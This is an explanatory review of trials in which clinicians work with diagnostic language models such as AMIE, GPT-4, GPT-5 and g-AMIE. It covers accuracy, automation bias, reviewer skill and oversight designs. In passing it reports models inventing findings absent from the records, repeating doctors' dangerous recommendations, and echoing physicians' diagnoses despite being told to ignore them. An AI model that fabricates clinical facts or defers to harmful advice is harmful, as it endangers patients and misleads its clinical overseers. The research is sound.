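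The subspecialists complained about unnecessary procedures or expensive tests three times for assisted cardiologists and six times for unassisted ones. Complaints about speculating on rare diseases or including too much detail were more common for assisted cardiologists. The counts are tiny and a language model sorted the complaints, so this is only weak evidence that cardiologists can use AMIE without adopting the tendency to order too many tests that it showed in 2024.

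### Time saved and hallucinations

The cardiologists estimated that AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases and delayed them in 18.7%, but their estimates varied widely. One of the nine reported saving more than half their time in 93% of their cases. Based on the percentages in the supplement, that cardiologist supplied 13 of the 25 cases with savings that large. Another reported a delay in seven cases out of ten. The most common complaint was that AMIE wrote too much.

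In seven cases (6.5%), the cardiologist reported what was probably a clinically significant hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in the patient's records. In one case, AMIE described abnormal ridges of muscle inside the heart that no imaging report had mentioned, then corrected itself when the cardiologist asked. AMIE also made mistakes because it lacked the test dates. It once interpreted two measurements of the heart's pumping strength as contradictory, when the patient had received treatment between them.

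The 6.5% covers only the hallucinations that cardiologists noticed. The cardiologist who reported the most delays also reported three of the seven hallucinations, despite assessing only ten of the 107 patients. This cardiologist may have had unlucky cases or a stricter definition, but may also have checked more carefully than the others.

### What the cardiology trial leaves open

The trial had no arm in which AMIE worked alone, and the subspecialists never graded AMIE's own assessments, so we can't tell whether a cardiologist with AMIE did better or worse than AMIE would have done alone. O'Sullivan and colleagues call autonomous use premature, citing the hallucinations, but acknowledge that their trial did not test it directly.

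Comparing the assisted cardiologists' 13.1% with AMIE's own error rate of 20.6% in the 2024 study does little to fill the gap, because the unassisted cardiologists' error rate was so different in the two studies. It was 10.8% in the 2024 study and 24.3% in this one, which had different cardiologists, different conditions and perhaps stricter judges.

The trial also used the records of past patients, so the cardiologists could not examine anyone or ask questions, and their plans did not affect anybody's care. It therefore supports the claim that AMIE helps general cardiologists write better assessments of complicated records. Trials in working clinics are needed to show whether patients would live longer or have fewer needless procedures.

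### Four trials outside cardiology

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the earliest of the four experiments. The experiment tested the PaLM 2 version of AMIE with 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE.

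The physicians' final lists contained the correct diagnosis in 44.4% of cases when they used search and 51.7% when they used AMIE. AMIE alone reached 59.1%, although it had only the text of each case and the physicians also had the images and tables. The search group improved by about 8 points over its first lists, another indication of how much a second look can help without a language model. The physicians assigned to AMIE happened to start lower, at about 31% compared with 36% for the search group, so the 7-point difference between the final scores may understate AMIE's help.

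AMIE mostly broadened the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses. They put the correct diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with a search engine, so AMIE hardly improved the choice of what to treat first. A longer list is still useful if it leads the physician to order the right test.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half had ChatGPT running GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, it scored 92%.

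The trial is famous for showing that AI didn't help, though a modest benefit remains possible because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. More surprisingly, physicians with access to a model that scored 92% scored far below it.

A companion trial examined decisions about how to manage a patient's care, which often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases, receiving information in stages, and could not change earlier answers. In one case, a 72-year-old developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, and the physicians had to decide on tests, blood thinners and follow-up.

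Physicians using GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for physicians using ordinary references and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. These scores look low because the scoring guides gave credit for every reasonable answer a panel of experts could think of, and nobody would list them all. The physicians using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than those using ordinary references.

The fourth trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), reused the six diagnostic cases and the scoring from the 2024 trial. The researchers wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4 assess the case itself, compare its assessment with the physician's, list the agreements and disagreements, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw GPT-4's opinion first and 43 gave their own answer first.

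Physicians averaged 85% when they saw GPT-4's output before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer, against 75% with conventional references. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw GPT-4's output second, so their gain is another before-and-after result. Comparing those first answers with the scores of the physicians who saw the output first gives better evidence, because the groups are separate. The unaided physicians in the 2024 trial scored 74% on the same cases, so there is no sign that the physicians in this trial held back on their first answers.

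| Trial | Model | What the score measures | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE on PaLM 2 | Correct diagnosis in a list of up to ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | Management decisions (mean) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
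| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with a custom prompt | Diagnostic reasoning (mean) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

### Why some trials show a gain and others little

The trials' results differ partly because the unassisted clinicians had different resources. In both of Goh's trials, they could use Google and UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult daily. The unassisted kidney doctors had no such resources, so any good reference would probably have produced some of the 20-point gain seen with GPT-5.

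The same caveat applies to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The study matters because the physicians had to take the history themselves, whereas the written cases supplied it. But the researchers banned outside references in both conditions, and one of them is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

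Only 8 of the 50 physicians in the 2024 diagnosis trial used language models every week, and Goh and colleagues suspected that poor prompting explained much of the gap between the physicians and GPT-4. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds. Physicians who used language models more than monthly gained 5 points and the rest gained nothing, but both estimates are far too uncertain to show whether experience made the difference. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one.

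The 2024 diagnosis trial and its 2026 successor used the same cases and scoring, which makes comparing them unusually informative. GPT-4's own score barely changed, so Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' larger gain to the way their system organised the collaboration. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed between the trials. About 39% of those in the later trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier one, and every session began with a demonstration.

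The kidney trial makes me think the interface matters more than training in prompting. About 40% of the doctors in its AI group had never used a language model, yet the group gained a lot. They didn't have to write prompts, because the researchers showed them GPT-5 suggestions that had been set in advance. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference in benefit between frequent and infrequent users, although their trial was too small to rule one out. If a hospital wants its doctors to benefit from a model, showing them a well-prepared answer may work better than a blank chat window and a course on prompting.

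Overall scores in the 2026 trial were similar whether the physician or GPT-4 answered first. But physicians who saw GPT-4's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient. One reason may be that GPT-4's answers tended to repeat the physician's, even though it had been explicitly instructed to disregard them. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues examined, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 had.

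A second opinion that repeats the first adds very little, but letting the model go first risks automation bias. In the 2024 heart study, the model and the doctor each assessed the case before either saw the other's answer, which is a fairly simple way to keep one from copying the other. It doesn't stop doctors from getting attached to their first answer, a tendency that McDuff and colleagues offer as one reason their physicians fell short of AMIE.

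How much a model helps depends on the difficulty of the cases, because it can help only where the clinician would have gone wrong and the model would not. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial of 68 students, gives an extreme example. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis, and none of those without one did. Across all the cases, the figures were 77.5% and 32.4%.

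Experienced doctors seeing common illnesses have much less to gain from assistance. The kidney cases, the journal puzzles and the Stanford heart patients were all hard for the people assessing them. Such cases are reasonable for studying how assistance helps generalists with problems beyond their expertise, but they are a poor basis for estimating its benefit over an ordinary day in primary care.

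In the two trials that shared six cases, 15 of the 19 points for each case were for naming three plausible diagnoses and giving the evidence for and against each. Only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A physician with an hour for six cases may leave some boxes half empty, while a model fills in every box without getting tired. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore partly reflects how completely it filled in the form.

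The management trial did not penalize wrong answers, so longer answers had an advantage. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. One physician also rated every response for potential harm, and the share that could have caused severe harm was almost the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%). The assisted physicians therefore thought of more good ideas, but there is no evidence that they made fewer dangerous suggestions. The cardiology trial is more encouraging because its judges looked for errors directly and found fewer with assistance.

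### Assisted clinicians compared with the model alone

None of the five trials in the table found that clinicians with a model outscored the model alone. The gap was negligible for management and for the custom GPT-4 system, but it reached 16 points in the 2024 diagnosis trial and almost 20 in the kidney trial. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis for 178 of the doctors' wrong first answers, but the doctors corrected only 85. Better models may widen the gap if doctors keep rejecting about half of the correct suggestions.

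This is the best evidence in these trials for autonomous use. If a physician's involvement lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis, supervision will cause some disease to be missed, and that harm has to be weighed against the errors supervision prevents.

But in all five trials, as in NOHARM, the models worked from tidy written cases and did not have to question a patient. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their diagnostic result to justify autonomous use. The scores also gave little weight to the errors that clinicians are best able to remove. A model that lists ten diagnoses loses no points if nine lead to pointless tests, and a physician gains none for deleting a far-fetched suggestion.

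The cardiology trial counted omissions and unnecessary care but did not test the model alone. The other trials tested the model alone but mostly counted correct answers. To choose between the two roles, researchers would need to test the model, the clinician and the pair on the same cases and have judges count both kinds of error in each set of answers.

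## Why a clinician's review catches some errors and lets others through

Doctors often use a sensitive test first and a specific one second, as O'Sullivan and colleagues imagined doing with AMIE and a cardiologist. For latent tuberculosis, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes giving everyone a skin test and running a second test only on those who react.

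A doctor who has read a model's answer may change their mind because of it, for better or worse, whereas a laboratory test comes out the same whether or not the laboratory knows the earlier result.

### Two judges who must agree

Suppose a patient gets a diagnosis only when the model and the generalist both say the disease is present. Neither knows the other's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) gives formulas for this case, which amount to:

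- Combined sensitivity = the model's sensitivity × the generalist's sensitivity.
- Combined specificity = 1 − (the model's false-alarm rate × the generalist's false-alarm rate).

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people whom a judge wrongly flags, or 1 minus the specificity.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 patients (2%) have the disease. The model has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The generalist has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Together they have 76% sensitivity (0.95 × 0.80) and 98.5% specificity (1 − (0.30 × 0.05)).

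| Who decides | Patients with the disease missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 2,940 | 6% |
| Generalist alone | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| Both must agree | 48 | 147 | 51% |

Requiring the model and the generalist to agree removes 95% of the model's false alarms, but the pair misses eight more patients than the generalist would alone, because the rule can only remove patients from the generalist's list. The general cardiologists in the heart study erred mostly by omission, so this rule would make their main fault slightly worse. Under this rule, the cardiologist who saw no genetic disease in the 69-year-old patient would have cancelled AMIE's correct referral.

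### When a flag helps

The pair finds more disease than the generalist alone only if the model's flag helps the generalist recognise patients they would otherwise overlook. Suppose the generalist, once prompted, recognises 95% of the 190 patients whom the model correctly flags. The pair then finds about 180 patients and misses about 20, half as many as the generalist would miss alone.

The danger is that the generalist also becomes more likely to accept the AI's false flags. If they still accept only 5% of these 2,940 flags, they raise 147 false alarms, and the pairing is a clear success. If they accept half, they raise 1,470, three times as many as they would alone.

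In this example, a generalist who reviews only flagged patients does better on both counts if they recognise more than 160 of the 190 true flags (84%) and accept fewer than 490 of the 2,940 false ones (one in six). A single accuracy score can't show whether a real doctor meets both conditions.

A family doctor also sees the patients whom the model has cleared. Ten of them have the disease, and a doctor who examines them as carefully as ever would find eight. The pair would then miss only about 12 people, though the doctor would also raise 343 false alarms among the healthy patients the model had cleared. This describes assistive use better than the veto rule does, and is more hopeful, but it assumes that the doctor doesn't relax when the model raises no concern. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern, in which a second test that tends to agree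 with the first becomes more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

### Errors that the model and the doctor share

The simple formulas also assume that the model and the generalist err on different patients. In practice they may read the same reports and stumble over the same unusual presentation. A correction for this appears in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep:

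- Combined sensitivity = the product of the sensitivities + the covariance among patients with the disease.
- Combined false-alarm rate = the product of the false-alarm rates + the covariance among healthy patients.

Covariance measures how much more often two judges both say yes than they would if their judgments were independent. If the generalist's false alarms in the example had a weak correlation of 0.2 with the model's, the pair's false alarms would rise from 147 to about 343. If the generalist said yes only to patients the model had also flagged, the pair would miss 40 people and raise 490 false alarms, the same as the generalist alone, so the model would have contributed nothing.

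Shared misses matter most when either the model or the generalist can raise a concern. Both would miss only 2 of the 200 patients with the disease if their errors were unrelated, but 10 if their errors fully overlapped.

The simulated consultations in Spain give some idea of how often physicians and an AI assistant make the same mistake. Cusacovich and colleagues had their assistant generate suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of consultations where the suggestion was hidden and 55.8% where it was displayed. The difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence for automation bias is weak. But the 38.8% suggests that doctors often make the same mistake as a model without any influence from it. One reason may be that the assistant heard only the answers to the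 physician's questions, so a line of questioning that misled one could mislead both.

A doctor can also mislead the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model diagnosed the case first alone, then with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, by between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 with its reasoning turned up, and by almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro.

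The notes also contained bad recommendations, which independent clinicians rated for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that could have killed a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models seem much better at rejecting a doctor's mistakes, but they can still repeat dangerous advice.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues measured automation bias by planting errors in a model's diagnostic advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2026). The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Half had unaltered suggestions for every case. For the other half, the researchers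 inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerve and muscle. The altered advice proposed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

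Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, their reasoning scores differed by about 23 points on the misleading cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who read a misleading one was probably larger.

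Everyone in the trial received AI suggestions, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it. But it does show that flawed advice can still mislead physicians who have taken such a course.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary image-reading model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a model that was biased for more than about one patient in five would lower clinicians' accuracy overall.

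Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These falls are probably larger than a clinic would see, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

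Clinicians may respond to wrong advice from an AI much as they do to wrong advice from a person. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

A model can also mislead a clinician by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high proportion of AI errors. Still, it suggests that doctors may examine patients less carefully after a model has cleared them. This matters for language models because most of their severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

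### How often clinicians reject correct advice

Other studies found the opposite problem. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. They switched to the correct answer in only 139 of the 1,384 instances (10%) in which they had been wrong and the AI was right. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 instances (86%).

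These dermatologists were reluctant to change their answers, so they rejected most of the bad advice but also nearly all of the good. They gained 139 correct answers and lost 82, so their accuracy hardly improved. The kidney doctors described earlier were more willing to change theirs and accepted about half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

Expertise may make this problem worse. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Some researchers see such results as a reason to drop human review.

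Doctors can also lose too much trust in an AI after it makes a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes reports of clinicians sharply losing trust after seeing an AI err, even though it was performing within its expected range. A doctor who at first accepts too many of a model's suggestions could therefore start rejecting too many after a memorable error.

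Advice can still help on balance when doctors use it imperfectly. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first and then saw GPT-4's opinion improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worsened it in 12, with the rest unchanged. But of the 43 physicians in that group, 14 never asked the system anything beyond the required input. All 14 still changed their answers without challenging its reasoning, though they may have checked it privately.

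### Why some errors are easier to catch

The test analogy works best in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support found more cancer without recalling more healthy women. It also cut the reading workload by 44%.

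Sánchez suggests that radiology differs from open-ended diagnosis in how much work it takes to check the AI's output. A radiologist can look at the spot an AI has marked, but a paragraph arguing for a rare diagnosis takes almost as much work to verify as to write, and it reads fluently whether or not it is true. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly, but it fits the evidence well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to confirm, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often.

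By the same logic, a generalist should spot a repeated scan more easily than a misread gene variant. The invented muscle test in Qazi's case was also easy to catch, because rereading the case would have exposed it, but it is hard to get a busy doctor to do that. Errors of knowledge need a different reviewer, such as a subspecialist. Catching a missing diagnosis requires a reviewer who thinks about the patient independently of the model's list.

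### Whether long use erodes the reviewer's skill

Doctors catch a model's mistakes using skills they may practise less once the model is there. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks polyps. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of those after.

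If the generalist in the example lost the same proportion of their sensitivity, they would miss about 74 of the 200 patients instead of 40 when working without the model. A hospital would notice this most when the software failed or a patient had a disease that the model handled badly.

The Polish result is a warning, but not strong evidence of lasting harm. Nobody randomised the endoscopists, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. The study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or were just less attentive without the prompts. Finding polyps on a screen is also a different task from working out a diagnosis.

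For students, the way an AI helps seems to matter more than whether they use one. Bihorac describes a randomised trial in which Fan and colleagues gave some fourth-year medical students in China an AI that answered questions on request, and others an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both AIs, the students faced one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. About a fifth of the students were missing from the analysis, and one case is a limited test of skill. But the results don't support the idea that keeping AI away from students is the best way to train future reviewers.

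### Safeguards and the evidence for them

**Answering before seeing the AI's advice** is the most common recommendation. Bihorac reports that Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises doctors to form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into software. The idea is sensible, but the trial evidence is disappointing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while an AI adviser became steadily less reliable. Physicians who recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who saw the recommendation first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's opinion first worked at least as well as answering first.

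Recording both the doctor's and the model's answers is still useful because it shows how often they differ and which one prevails. Sánchez proposes testing such disagreement rates as a safety measure. A hospital could then discover, before a patient is harmed, that its doctors almost never or almost always overrule the model.

**Keeping the doctor's opinion from the model** has better support. Experiments by Lopez and colleagues show that a mistaken opinion can make a model's answer less accurate, and software can easily send the model the patient's record without the doctor's conclusions. If the doctor does share an opinion, saying that it is uncertain helps. With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, doing so recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

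Lopez and colleagues also ran each model 20 times on the same notes and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models had repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal recommendations, and this filter cut that to 5.3%. The filter requires many runs for each patient and might discard a correct idea that the model produces only occasionally. No doctor took part in these simulations, so the effect on actual decisions is unknown.

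**Showing the model's reasons** has helped clinicians little in trials. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, some clinicians saw which parts of the X-ray had driven the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they reduced the damage from biased predictions by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% with an explanation added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

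A language model can link each statement to a line in the patient's record or a guideline, which is more useful than highlighting an image. Sánchez cites a review that favours this kind of sourcing over written justifications. Such links would probably have exposed the invented muscle test, since there was nothing to link to. But this is an inference from how such errors arise, and the image trials don't test it. Links also can't help a clinician notice a diagnosis that the model never mentioned.

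**Showing the model's uncertainty** should help doctors decide when to trust it, and *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for interfaces that do so. Leaving doctors to estimate the model's reliability themselves works less well. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports on 20 general physicians in Japan, half of whom had to judge for each case whether to trust the AI. This group got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group's judgements about trust were correct in 61.5% of cases. When those judgements were correct, the physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases accurately, compared with only 20.8% when they were wrong. Accurate judgements about trust therefore seem valuable,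 but asking doctors to make them does not ensure that they are accurate.

**Selective referral** avoids this difficulty by sending doctors only the cases the model is unsure about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) evaluated the approach on chest X-rays from patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI was more accurate on the easier images and the physicians on the harder ones. Having the AI read every image first and refer the uncertain ones to physicians worked better than using either alone.

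This is the most promising result for dividing the work, because it assigns cases to the model or to doctors according to which handles them better. But it comes from one image-reading task, and a dialogue model would need an equally reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Selective referral also means the model works alone on every case where its confidence is high, so its confident mistakes reach patients unreviewed. A clinic using this approach would also need doctors to assess a random sample of those cases without first seeing the model's answer.

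## Letting the model take the history and a physician approve the advice

Selective referral leaves some patients with advice that no doctor has seen. Asynchronous oversight instead sends every case to a physician after the model has finished talking to the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, by Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE built to work this way, and reports a trial of it with actors as patients.

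The idea comes from ordinary practice in some clinics, where a physician must countersign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a junior doctor or a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat) has proposed. Vedadi and colleagues extend this to all individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis, test, treatment, referral or lifestyle change tailored to the patient.

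### From the first question to the approved message

g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its interview has three phases. The first two, a general history and then questions that separate the candidate diagnoses, follow the pattern of the AMIE consultation described earlier. The third is different because g-AMIE may not present a diagnosis. Instead, it summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct or add to it, answers what questions it can, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

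Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. A second agent therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice. It gets at most three attempts per reply, to limit the patient's wait.

Advice is hard to tell from information. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations, and their agreement was only 80%. The researchers used the labels of the two students who agreed most often as the standard, and the checking agent matched it 96% of the time. That figure probably overstates the agent's accuracy, because the researchers had also used these conversations to tune its instructions.

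After the interview, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a format doctors have used for decades. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. The agent writes the subjective and objective sections first and bases the assessment and plan on them. It must write "N/A" under any heading in the first two sections for which the conversation supplied nothing, which makes some of the gaps visible. It then turns the note into a plain-language message to the patient.

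The physician sees all this on one screen, which Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen, and all of them wanted access to the full conversation. They were right, because a reviewer can't check the note against anything else on the screen.

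### The trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently. Physician assistants, also called physician associates, treat patients under varying degrees of supervision. An actor played each scenario three times in a text chat, once each with g-AMIE, a primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant.

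The 20 primary care physicians in the comparison group were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had medians of eight and six years. All of them had to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving individual advice and write the same kind of note and message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if responsible for the patient. A further 19 physicians rated the results.

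| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

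No rater thought that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice, so its failures were all doubtful cases. The raters found definite advice in 15% of the physicians' interviews and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But only one rater judged each case, and the students' disagreements suggest that another rater might have judged some cases differently.

g-AMIE also took fuller histories. Each scenario had a list of ten red-flag symptoms worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Vedadi and colleagues caution that a good clinician wouldn't ask about every item on such a list.

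The advantage was much smaller for management plans. An automated grader found that g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the steps the scenario writers had listed, compared with about 33–34% for the human groups' plans. All three groups left out most of the expected steps.

The human results are weak evidence of how these clinicians would perform in an ordinary clinic. None of them had trained for this workflow, and medical schools teach doctors to form and test diagnoses as they talk with patients. One physician broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood work to adjust her medication, which would be appropriate in a normal consultation. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Google's announcement of the study, write that the results "should not be interpreted to mean that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians".

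Comparing g-AMIE's drafts before and after physician review is more useful, because the reviewers were experienced physicians and their task was closer to their usual work.

### How review changed the drafts

The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. They rarely approved its work without edits, and in half of the cases they made a change to the plan that they considered clinically significant. They often added a test or a more urgent level of care, and they shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the differential diagnosis.

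But the independent raters did not find the edited versions better. Editing improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in twenty. Edits to the plans tended to worsen the choice of tests and improve the follow-up.

The same reviewers improved the diagnoses in 20% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues point out that part of the contrast may be regression towards the mean. A draft that starts out very good has more room to get worse, whoever edits it.

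The raters thought the reviewers' final decision was appropriate in only 50% of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician hadn't edited the message properly, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information. If experienced physicians differ this much over the same transcript, the advice a patient gets will depend a good deal on which physician reviews the case.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what a note is for. In interviews after the trial, reviewers said they edited notes for several readers at once, including other clinicians and billing staff. A rater looking for a complete differential diagnosis could easily mark down a note that a reviewer had shortened for a busy colleague. The reviewers also had no training in the task.

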